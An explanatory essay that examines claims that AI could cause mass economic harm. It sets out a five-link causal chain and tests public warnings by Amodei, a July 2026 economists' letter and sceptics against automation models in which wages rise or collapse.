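# Could AI-driven economic change cause mass harm? The claims and the evidence for them

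## What the claim says and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a human mind, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or answering a customer. Some economists, AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that more capable AI could take away most people's income from work, and that mass poverty, deaths, violent unrest or a lasting loss of political power could follow. Many economists doubt this. Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, and earlier predictions of permanent mass unemployment did not come true.

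People could end up with fewer goods even as machines produce more, because people in a market economy have to buy their goods, and most of them do so with wages. A baker who loses her job to automation and finds no other at a decent wage may have less money to spend, even if the shops stock more bread.

The general version of this answer comes from the study of famines. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) treats starvation as some people not having enough to eat, which can happen even when the country has enough food. Whether people can eat depends on their entitlement, meaning the goods they can lawfully obtain by growing, earning, trading or receiving them. A peasant with land can eat the crop whatever happens to the rest of the economy, but a factory worker has only labour to sell and needs someone to buy it. Sen noted that formal models of a market economy usually assume that everyone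 could survive without trading, an assumption that fails for most people in modern societies.

In an imaginary country of ten people, nine work for a wage of 10 each, and one owns the machines and receives 30. National income is 120, and a year's food costs 4 per person. Better machines then triple national income to 360, but the wage drops to 3 because the machines do nearly everything the workers did. The workers now receive 27 in total and the owner receives 333. The workers can no longer pay for their food, even though the country is three times as rich. If the state taxes the owner's income at 25% and divides the money among the workers, each worker gets 9.25 on top of the wage of 3. That makes 12.25, which is more than they earned before the better machines came, and the owner still has about 250. A stake in the machines would have helped the workers just as well.

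The price of food could also rise above 4. Sen observed that when one group grows richer and buys more, prices can rise for everybody else, so some people can go hungry because others prosper. The best-known case is Bengal in 1943. Jeffrey Sachs, in a 1998 tribute to Sen, wrote that the famine happened during an economic boom, though scholars still argue over how much food Bengal had. Sen credited social security for the absence of famines in rich countries. He thought high average income would not have been enough, given how many people in Britain and America were out of work at the time.

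### The chain

A claim of mass harm from AI needs five things to be true, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. **AI does the work more cheaply than people do.** Ability alone is not enough. Even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task that human workers can do, might leave some tasks to people, because computing power is scarce and has other uses, as Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, points out. The link breaks if AI stays too unreliable or too dear for a large part of the work.
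2. **Income from work falls, and new work does not restore it.** The link breaks if people who lose their jobs find new ones that pay about as well, or if AI makes the remaining human work so productive that wages rise.
3. **Other income does not fill the gap.** Benefits, pensions, a universal basic income, dividends and family help all count here. The link breaks if enough of that money reaches the people who have lost wages.
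4. **People go without necessities, or order breaks down.** The link breaks if food, housing and medicine become cheap enough for a small income to cover, or if the state hands them out directly, provided that people also bear the loss of their wages peacefully.
5. **The harm is not repaired.** Recessions end, and governments change course after disasters. The link breaks if a recovery or a new policy gives people back what they lost. Nothing gives back lives, so for deaths this link means that the dying goes on.

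### Seven outcomes under one name

People who predict an economic disaster from AI may mean higher unemployment, lower wages, a lower labour share of income, absolute deprivation, excess deaths, violence, or a lasting loss of political power. Only the last four amount to mass harm, which means severe loss to a large share of a population. Absolute deprivation is going without food, shelter or medicine. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected without the shock.

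Unemployment, wages and the labour share can each move without the others. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land; in the imaginary country it fell from 75 per cent to 7.5. A falling labour share is not a reliable sign that workers are getting poorer, though many writers treat it as one. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so if the share drops by a tenth while output per hour rises by a quarter, the wage goes up by an eighth. In the United States the share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the share since 1954 accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages up to 2019, and that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries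 they studied. Their result assumes competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall where the share falls because firms have gained market power. The estimates also come from fitting a standard formula to past data, which makes them a weak guide to an economy with AGI. In Restrepo's model of such an economy, the labour share goes to zero while average wages end up higher than before AGI.

Political power fits the chain least well, because a population could live comfortably on state payments, which would break the third link, and still lose its say over a government that no longer needs its work or taxes. Autor and Kausik raise a milder version of this worry. Countries rich in minerals often have a low labour share, great inequality and a poor democratic record, although Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund, has stayed a democracy.

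### Tasks, machines and pay

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks, since machines seldom take over a whole occupation at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making and selling a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Either a person or a machine can do each of these tasks. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it does the worker's task, and a complement if it makes the worker's own task more valuable, as a loom does for the person who repairs looms.

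The same AI can compete with some workers and complement others. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the pay of workers who compete with AI falls along with the price of AI, while the pay of workers who build it or work alongside it grows faster than the economy. The workers who compete with AI move into tasks it does not do, at lower wages, rather than becoming unemployed, so a low unemployment rate can hide their lost pay.

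Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects of new technology on the demand for workers. Displacement is the loss of a task because a machine now does it. The productivity effect works the other way: cheaper production raises output, and with it the need for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people. The contest between displacement and reinstatement has a simple form. Line up the economy's tasks from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the newest at the top, and let machines do everything up to a point *I*. In the simplest case the labour share is then

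labour share = *N* − *I*

If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers get 60 per cent of income. Automation that raises *I* to 0.5 cuts their share to 50 per cent, and new tasks that raise *N* to 1.1 bring it back to 60 per cent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks kept past automation from pushing labour's share of income steadily towards zero. About half of American job growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that, over the three decades before they wrote, automation displaced workers faster while the creation of new tasks for them weakened. They conclude that the technology most likely to reduce the demand for labour is a mediocre one, only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because it displaces them without adding much output.

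In the standard account, competition pushes a worker's wage towards their marginal product, the extra output a firm gets from employing one more such worker. Suppose one more baker adds bread worth £100 a day. A bakery that pays £120 loses money on the last baker and will let someone go. If a bakery pays £60, a rival can offer £70 and still make a profit, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to £100. Real labour markets fit this account less neatly, since employers often have more bargaining power than it assumes. But nothing in this process depends on what a baker needs to live on. If a machine costing £20 a day could do the whole job, no bakery would pay a baker much more than £20, whatever the price of food. Competition therefore does not guarantee even a subsistence wage, which just covers what a person needs to stay alive.

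### The lump of labour, and two ways to lose work

The usual reply to fears about automation is that they rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed number of jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, accept the point as a general rule, since technical progress creates extra income that can support more jobs. The reply is a valid objection to any forecast that counts the jobs AI could do and treats the total as future unemployment.

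That objection does not work against a claim about wages. An essay by the research institute Epoch AI argues that a job always exists for someone willing to work for next to nothing. The essay gives the same answer to the argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. People could gain from trading with AGI and still earn too little to eat. The essay also argues that low wages need not mean hunger, because people may live on dividends, welfare or charity.

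Korinek and Stiglitz recognise two sound reasons why technology might cause unemployment. Wages may fail to adjust. Employers often pay more than the market requires because workers who feel cheated work less hard, and a fall in the value of labour then leads to fewer jobs instead of lower pay. In a grimmer variant, which Stiglitz first described for poor countries, a worker's output is worth less than the worker's food. An employer who paid only what the output is worth would have a workforce too hungry to work, and so hires nobody.

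The other reason is that machines can remove jobs faster than people find or create new ones, especially when the new jobs need different skills or are in another city. Korinek and Stiglitz offer the Great Depression as an example. In their account, one of several that economists have proposed, rapid progress in farming cut farm prices and incomes, so farmers bought fewer goods from the towns, and rural workers could not afford to retrain and move until wartime spending paid for it. Such a transition ends, but it can last for years, and people without savings or benefits may not be able to support themselves that long.

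### An old worry with a new premise

The worry goes back at least to Ricardo, who had assumed that machinery benefited every class but changed his mind in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and gets back goods worth £15,000, a profit of £2,000. One year, he has half the men build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit from the goods, he has £5,500 left for wages, less than half the previous amount. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machines was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions in practice arrive gradually, that higher real profits lead to new savings and new hiring, and that a country that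 refused machines would drive its capital abroad.

John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), using it for unemployment that arises when ways of saving labour are found faster than new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. In a 1983 chapter reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), Wassily Leontief argued that computers would do to mental work what engines had done to physical work, and compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced. He proposed shorter hours and income transfers. American unemployment had been close to 10 per cent in 1982, and it later fell. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) describes similar alarms in 1927 and 1964.

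Earlier machines left large areas of work that only people could do, and displaced workers moved there or into new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks. With AGI that assumption would fail, because machines could take over new tasks as they appeared (*I* could rise whenever *N* did). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) builds this into its definition of transformative AI, which is technology that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. If such AI arrives and is cheap to run, the past two centuries of reinstatement will be a poor guide to its effects. Otherwise that history remains the best guide available, and economists who see AI as one more wave of automation are probably right. The disagreement is therefore largely about the first link.

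### What kind of evidence bears on which link

Evidence on the first link comes from tests of AI systems, their running costs and current labour statistics. Labour statistics also show whether the second link has begun to hold. Exposure studies, which estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, address only the first link and do not forecast job loss. There are no data on the second link under AGI, so economists use models to show which assumptions lead to which wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys the field, cites work in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI.

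Models also show that the winners could often afford to compensate the losers. Whether they would depends on politics, which Korinek and Stiglitz expressly leave out of their paper. The evidence on that question includes comparisons between states, especially between governments that depend on their people's work and taxes and those that depend on oil or mineral revenue. The evidence for the fourth link comes from history, including famines, and from natural experiments, which use an event outside people's control, such as a plant closure, to separate cause from coincidence. Most of these experiments follow workers who lost their jobs while the economy around them carried on, which is less severe than the situation the warnings describe. The evidence for the fifth link comes from history and political comparison, and is thinner than for any other link.

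Public warnings, scenarios and forecasts usually cover several of the steps from AI to mass harm at once. A warning is evidence of what its signers believe, and its weight depends on what they know about each step. A scenario describes how events could unfold but doesn't give a probability. It can reveal a missing step, but vivid detail doesn't make the outcome more likely. Forecasts give probabilities, but often for a milder outcome than mass harm, such as a rise in unemployment.

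## Public warnings and how to test them

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He described a future he thought very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs".

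In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares AI with the mechanisation of farming. Machines first took over parts of the farmer's work. If a machine does nine tenths of a job, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Once machines did nearly everything, people moved to factory jobs and later to office jobs, and wages kept rising. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, for four reasons. First, AI is improving faster than people can adapt. Second, it covers so many mental abilities that someone who loses a junior job in finance may not find a similar one in law or consulting, and it will probably be good at any new jobs as well. Third, it has tended to progress from mediocre to very good work across many tasks, so it may hit people of lower intellectual ability hardest. Retraining would not help them much, and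 he fears they could become an "underclass" with very low pay or none. Fourth, developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for people.

All four reasons concern the first two links of the chain, that AI does the work more cheaply and that new work does not restore the lost wages. Amodei himself writes that speed makes the transition more painful but does not prevent a recovery. His point about new jobs is stronger, because people can't recover by moving into work that AI also does.

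He claims much less about the rest of the chain. He does not predict that other income will fail to make up for lost wages. He thinks growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible and wants governments to tax the gains. He suggested to Axios a levy of perhaps 3 per cent on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. He also does not predict hunger or deaths from lost jobs. His gravest economic fear is about political power. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that extreme wealth could leave a few people in control of policy. He leaves the details to other writers, and does not explain why citizens who still had the vote could not use it to take back control.

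Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported in May that Amodei was changing his account of white-collar jobs. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. This finding about 2026 does not rule out a forecast for 2030, and Amodei had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, so it is a weaker rebuttal of him than Fortune (2026) suggested.

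### A letter of four sentences

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson organised the open letter *We Must Act Now* (2026) with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and released it through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab on 13 July. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* put the total at nearly 2,000 later that week. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

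In the four-sentence letter, the signers write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They say it could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring large-scale job displacement, they write, as well as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now so that AI complements people and benefits society.

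The letter's first three sentences each contain "may" or "could". The letter gives no probability or number of jobs, and does not mention wages, poverty, hunger or violence. It therefore raises only the early part of the chain, and only as a possibility. The signers' only unhedged claim is that people must act, but they do not name a policy.

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked that sentence. He objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that AI does need steering, because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Cunningham, who backed the letter for a milder reason, compared the situation to driving in fog and wanted a joint effort to see more clearly. Yoshua Bengio,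 a computer scientist who also signed, went further than the letter in a separate statement. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he warned that relying on market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind".

Axios attributed the broad agreement to the letter's "tight and vague" wording. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect change to take several decades, and the excited think AI can create more work than it removes. Tawil places Korinek among the alarmed, Acemoglu among the patient, and Brynjolfsson among the more cautious of the excited. All three backed the letter, so its many signatures are very weak evidence of what economists expect to happen, though they are good evidence that economists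 take the question seriously.

### The sceptics

The columnist Ezra Klein argues the opposite in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). He writes that economists are "quite skeptical" of mass joblessness. He did not poll them, and relies mainly on Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Eldar Maksymov, a professor of accounting at Arizona State University.

Imas argues that something is always scarce, and that people earn their living from it. Food was scarce once, then manufactured goods, then technical knowledge. If AI makes knowledge plentiful, Imas expects people to spend more on things they value because another person provides them, such as a tutor who knows their children. Coffee shops, for example, stayed in business after people could make espresso at home. Maksymov gives the example of the electronic spreadsheet, which from 1979 did in minutes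 what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years because clients wanted far more analysis once it became cheaper.

Both men dispute that income from work will fall. Klein mostly agrees with them, though he doesn't rule out mass unemployment. But he also worries about the third link, whether other income will make up for lost wages. He thinks the United States might cope worse if AI displaced 8 million workers than if it displaced 80 million. The pandemic affected so many people at once that the government provided income support on a huge scale. Competition from China eliminated roughly 2 million jobs, concentrated in particular places, and the people who lost them got very little help. If Klein is right, even modest job losses could leave the people affected without enough support.

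Other surveys of economists look less settled than his summary. Weldon's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* describes a panel that expected AI to change the job market but left open whether technology would cause unemployment this time. The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists whether AI would lead to a net loss of jobs. Five said yes, eight expected no change and two expected growth, according to Bharat Chandar, one of the five. The question had no time limit and did not define a net loss. Chandar explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that he was thinking of a span of about fifty years and of the share of adults in their prime working years who work or look for work. He expects that share to fall mainly because people will be rich enough not to need a job, which he sees as good news, but a newspaper could count his answer as a warning.

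### What testimony is worth

Most people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, and most people who study labour markets do not, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. There are exceptions, since Korinek and Acemoglu disagree and both are economists. AI developers have authority on what machines will soon be able to do because they have seen systems that the public has not. Labour economists know more about how employers and workers respond when a machine can do part of a job. Neither kind of expertise shows whether a parliament will vote to support people who have no work, or whether those people would riot.

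Some of the people giving these warnings have a financial interest in AI, which is a reason for caution. A company head who says that AI can replace half of all junior office staff is also describing a product that employers might want to buy, and Amodei gave his interview after a day on stage promoting his company's models. He tells critics who call the warning hype to ask "what if they're right?" That is a reason to prepare, but not evidence that the warning is true. In his favour, he proposed a tax on his own industry and admitted it was against his interest. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six affiliated with OpenAI among the signers of the July letter, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise it.

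Reassuring the public can also be profitable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has written that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Voters who believe him have less reason to demand taxes or limits on those companies. Even the layoffs that executives attribute to AI are doubtful evidence. Klein suggests that some of these firms may be reversing earlier overhiring and telling investors what they most want to hear.

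Interests like these justify giving less weight to a bare assertion, but not to an argument, which a listener can check whoever makes it. Speakers often leave out part of the argument, though. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI and sort their premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent had at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal premises.

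On employment, Koçak and her colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 2,358 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in only 36.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 82 per cent for the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity. So the optimist and the pessimist could usually both be right about employment, perhaps because one was talking about average income and the other about junior programmers. In one comparison, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will correct itself without government help. More evidence could settle those disputes, but not their disagreement about values, such as whether the transition is worth the loss of stability.

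The study covers the guests of one podcast. It used models to infer the speakers' unstated premises, on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, and human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the habit of leaving out causes is easy to see in the warnings and reassurances above.

### Five tests

Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to find the missing parts of a warning. They separate the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of any way to recover, and they insist on a separate explanation for each. The paper is about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control, and it contains no data on jobs and no probabilities, but its method also applies to economic harm.

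Suppose AI replaces most of the office staff in a city, which is the initiating failure. The people laid off stop eating out, and the damage spreads to restaurants, which close. Unemployment benefit should keep families fed, but it runs out after six months and the government does not extend it. No new employers arrive, and the next election changes nothing. Proof that the office staff lost their jobs would support only the first step in this sequence.

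Sienicki and Sienicki also caution sceptics that a safeguard against one path to disaster may leave others open. For example, evidence that benefits would keep everybody fed would not show that people would keep their political power.

Five tests follow for any public claim about AI and mass harm.

1. It names an outcome, a size and a date. "Disruption" could mean new software or the loss of a livelihood, and "could" fits a chance of 5 per cent as well as one of 80.
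2. It gives a cause for every link. A prediction of hunger has to explain why AI takes the work, why other jobs pay too little, and why families cannot buy food with money from elsewhere.
3. It explains why safeguards and repair fail. Rich countries have benefits, central banks and elections. They may prove inadequate, but the speaker has to say why.
4. Something observable would count against it. If every possible set of unemployment figures fits the claim, the figures cannot support it either.
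5. It does not slide from exposure to job loss, or from job loss to death.

According to the think tank AEI, economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually automate tasks that take up about a quarter of American working hours, but they expect it to displace only 6 to 7 per cent of jobs. A headline that treated this exposure as job loss would overstate their forecast about fourfold. Even the lower figure is not a forecast of unemployment, because displaced workers may find other work.

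*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that surveys the dangers of AI, defines catastrophic risks as those that affect about a tenth of the world's population, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. It then includes mass unemployment because it could destabilise economies and cause unrest. It might, but most forms of unrest are far less deadly than a plague, and the claim that unrest would cause harm on that scale needs a separate argument.

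A claim that fails these tests may still be true. The listener just has less reason to believe it.

### Rewriting a headline

Amodei's warning to Axios gives sizes and a rough date, which is more than most. It still leaves a good deal open. In the interview AI could "wipe out" the jobs, while in the essay it could "displace" them, and a few paragraphs later they are "being disrupted". A version that somebody could check might read:

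> By the end of May 2030, the number of people in entry-level office jobs in the United States will be half what it was in May 2025, mainly because employers use AI to do the work. Unemployment will have stayed above 10 per cent for at least six months. The probability of both is *p*.

Amodei did not choose these details and might reject some of them. "Entry-level office jobs" would have to be defined by a fixed list of occupations and a limit on experience. A recession could also cut hiring, so showing that AI was the main cause would require comparing those jobs with similar ones that AI cannot do. The deadline runs from the interview, so repeating the warning does not extend it. Amodei would also have to give a value for *p*.

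The interview contains no calculation connecting the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs to unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent. American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March 2026, so reaching 10 per cent would take a rise of 5.7 points. Suppose AI removed half of these jobs, and everyone who lost one kept looking for work without finding it. For those losses alone to raise unemployment to 10 per cent, entry-level office jobs would have to make up at least 11.4 per cent of the labour force. For unemployment to reach 20 per cent, they would have to make up at least 31.4 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent would therefore probably require further job losses, either among experienced staff or in businesses that lose customers.

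Hiring figures for junior office workers would be an obvious early test of the forecast. If hiring kept pace with the rest of the labour market until late 2027, the forecast would look weaker. However, Axios reported a common expectation that the change would come gradually and then suddenly, so someone who believed the forecast could explain away several years of little change. Tawil's list of indicators helps because it includes how reliably AI completes real work and how much firms spend on AI. Both should rise well before employers can do without half of their junior staff.

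Even if the rewritten forecast came true, it would not amount to mass harm. The United States recovered from similar unemployment after 1982. A warning of mass harm would need a further prediction, perhaps that the share of Americans who cannot afford enough food will have doubled by 2032, despite benefits, and will still be rising. Amodei does not predict that in the interview or the economic part of his essay.

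### How a guess became a model result

In his Epoch AI essay on wages after AGI, Matthew Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He introduced both figures with "I would guess".

Barnett argues that machine labour could multiply faster than the other things production needs, such as land and energy. His equations show when this would lower wages but do not include probabilities, and he drew an illustrative curve from numbers he openly made up. Those guesses also account for factors outside the equations, including laws that might protect human workers and customers who might prefer to hire people. Barnett said he was not arguing that people would starve, but he did not rule out that they might eventually lose their other wealth through expropriation or revolution.

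Later in 2025, Grey and Segerie repeated the figures in their textbook chapter. They wrote that "economic models suggest there's roughly a 33% chance" that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 per cent chance within a century. They cited only Barnett for the sentence.

The sentence presents Barnett's personal judgement as the output of several models and changes "1 in 3" to 33 per cent, which sounds more like a measurement. It appears in a section on mass unemployment, although Barnett was writing about pay, and it omits his caveat about starvation. A reader who concluded that economists had calculated a one-in-three chance of mass starvation would be wrong about where the number came from and what it refers to. Tawil quotes the same forecast in an endnote and keeps Barnett's "I would guess".

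Barnett's own version does well on the tests. He specifies an outcome, two dates, two probabilities and a cause for the fall in wages, and is clear about what he is not claiming. The main weakness is that the 20-year figure depends on AGI arriving in time, and the essay has no argument about when it will arrive.

### The same tests for reassurance

"Technology has always created jobs" is broadly correct about the past, but it is a weak forecast about AI because it leaves out how many jobs there will be, what they will pay and how long people will wait for them. Andreessen's "never will" also rules out any counterevidence in advance. And the number of jobs is a poor guide to how people live, since it can hold steady while pay falls, or drop because people have grown rich, as Chandar expects.

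Maksymov's account of the spreadsheet is better because it gives a cause. If AI lets one accountant do the work of two, accounting firms will need as many accountants as before only if clients buy twice as much accounting. After 1979, clients bought far more than twice as much. Demand for food, as Tawil points out, did not keep up with productivity, and farm employment collapsed. Farm workers found other jobs, but Amodei argues that AI could do the new work too, and we can't test that argument by looking at earlier machines.

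Imas argues that people may want a human tutor even when a machine teaches better, so the argument doesn't require AI to be bad at anything. Amodei doubts that this preference could employ nearly everyone, and notes that many people already find it easier to discuss their personal problems with AI than with a therapist. Both sides could say in advance what evidence would favor them. If households spend a growing share of their income on human tutors, carers and therapists while good AI versions cost almost nothing, Imas is probably right.

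Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal offers a narrower reassurance. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) summarises his case that evidence of AI destroying jobs is missing, and that employment in software, supposedly one of the most vulnerable fields, is at a record high. Anyone can check this, and it is a fair answer to people who say the collapse has begun, but it is weak evidence about employment in 2030. The absence of job losses so far does not prove that none are coming, just as exposure to AI does not prove job loss.

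*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) avoids both kinds of overstatement by describing two futures and the problem each would bring. In one, people fail to foresee which new kinds of expertise will be valuable, and the task is to move workers from old jobs to new ones while pay changes. In the other, machines are so much better and cheaper that human expertise loses its economic value. The central problem would then be one that retraining could not solve, which is how to keep democracy stable once wages no longer spread income through the population.

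## Economic models in which wages fall below the cost of living

Economists use models in place of data on AGI. In these models, wages collapse under one set of assumptions and rise under another. The models can't establish which assumptions will turn out to be true, or whether people with low wages would go hungry.

### Machines as extra workers

Korinek and Stiglitz start from a single equation:

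*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Output, *Y*, depends on capital, *K*, and labour. Capital here means ordinary buildings and equipment, and labour is the sum of human labour, *H*, and machine labour, *M*. The main assumption, which allows the two to be added, is that a unit of machine labour does exactly what a unit of human labour does, so employers don't care which they buy. Economists call such inputs perfect substitutes. Korinek and Stiglitz also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output, and enough competition for each input to earn its marginal product.

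Under constant returns, those earnings add up to the whole of output, with nothing left over. Now add one unit of machine labour. Output rises by the marginal product of labour, which equals the wage, *w*, and the owner of the new machine collects *w*. That uses up all the extra output. But capital has become scarcer relative to labour, since more workers and machines compete to use each workshop. The return on capital, *r*, therefore rises a little and the wage falls a little. No spare output exists to pay for capital's gain, so it has to come from the labour that was there already:

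(*H* + *M*) × fall in *w* = *K* × rise in *r*

Human workers bear the part of the loss that belongs to *H*, and the owners of existing machine labour bear the rest.

A standard formula for output shows how large the effect could be. It is *Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is all labour, human and machine. Labour then earns two thirds of output, and the wage is proportional to the cube root of capital per unit of labour. Suppose a country has a million workers who each earn £30,000 a year. Machines arrive that can do the work of another seven million people, and later the stock of capital grows eightfold.

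| | At the start | Eight times the labour | Eight times the capital too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | £30,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 |
| Human workers' total pay | £30 billion | £15 billion | £30 billion |
| Income of machine labour's owners | none | £105 billion | £210 billion |
| Income of capital's owners | £15 billion | £60 billion | £120 billion |
| National income | £45 billion | £180 billion | £360 billion |

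Eight times the labour with the same capital halves the wage, because the cube root of an eighth is a half. Workers' losses and capital owners' gains cancel only for a single added unit of labour. After an increase this large, owners of capital gain far more than workers lose. Eight times the capital restores the wage. In the last column, people earn what they did at the start, but their share of national income has fallen from 67 per cent to 8 per cent.

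Investors have a reason to build the missing capital, since its return has quadrupled. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think wages could hold up in the long run if capital is easy to produce. But they cite research in which the rest of the capital stock takes decades to adjust to a major labour-saving technology, and wages usually dip in the meantime. If investors anticipate the machines and build the other capital early, wages can rise for a while.

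### When land runs short

The supply of some inputs doesn't grow, however high their price goes. Suppose that half of capital's role in the formula belongs to land, so that *Y* = *K*^(1/6) × *L*^(2/3) × land^(1/6). The wage again starts at £30,000. Capital and labour grow together, which was enough to keep the wage from falling before, but the amount of land stays the same. The wage falls to about £21,200 when capital and labour have both grown eightfold, to £15,000 at 64 times their starting amounts, and to £7,500 at 4,096 times.

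More saving would not bring the wage back up. To restore the old wage after a 64-fold rise in labour, capital would have to grow 4,096-fold, and its return would drop to a sixty-fourth of the original level. Hardly anyone would invest at that return. By the time the wage has halved, landowners' income has grown 32-fold. Better technology could still keep the wage from falling, but in this example it would have to raise productivity by about 12 per cent every time capital and labour doubled.

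Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same result in general form: if something essential is in fixed supply, real wages fall and the owners of that thing collect the gains. They add that workers could lose even if production needed no land, because they need land to live on and would have to outbid richer people for it. Taxing land would not reduce its supply, so in principle the state could use the revenue to compensate workers without harming production.

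In these equations, the wage can fall below the cost of living. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that employers may stop hiring below that level. The abstract of their paper refers to a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. In their version, the growing population consists of AI systems that act for themselves and buy energy and materials to make more AI systems. At first these systems mostly buy things people have little use for, such as silicon, and people gain from trading with them. Later the systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford to live as they did.

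Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this would have to look like a famine. The population could shrink because couples decide they can't afford children. People also own the land at the start, and a ban on selling it to AI systems could give them a kind of reservation to live on. The scenario assumes that people do not or cannot own the AI, and Korinek and Stiglitz admit that it takes some suspension of disbelief. If people do own the machines, the income from them goes to some humans, and the problem becomes how to distribute it.

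### A race between automation and saving

In the model so far, machines can do everything from the start. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines taking over gradually. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine would need for each. As computing power grows, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking. People can still do those tasks too, and only people can do the rest. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

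In a hypothetical economy with ten units of capital and one unit of labour, machines can do half the tasks. All the capital is used for those tasks and people do the rest, so each automated task has ten times as many resources as each human one. Labour is scarce, so wages are high. As machines become able to do more tasks, the capital spreads over more of them and the people crowd into fewer. The threshold comes when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, at which point automated and human tasks have equal resources. Beyond it, employers put some people back to work on automated tasks, where a person is worth no more than a unit of capital, and everybody's wage drops to that level.

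Wages can keep rising until automation is very close to the threshold. With ten units of capital and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards begin a fall of about 85 per cent. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be poor evidence against a later collapse, at least in this model.

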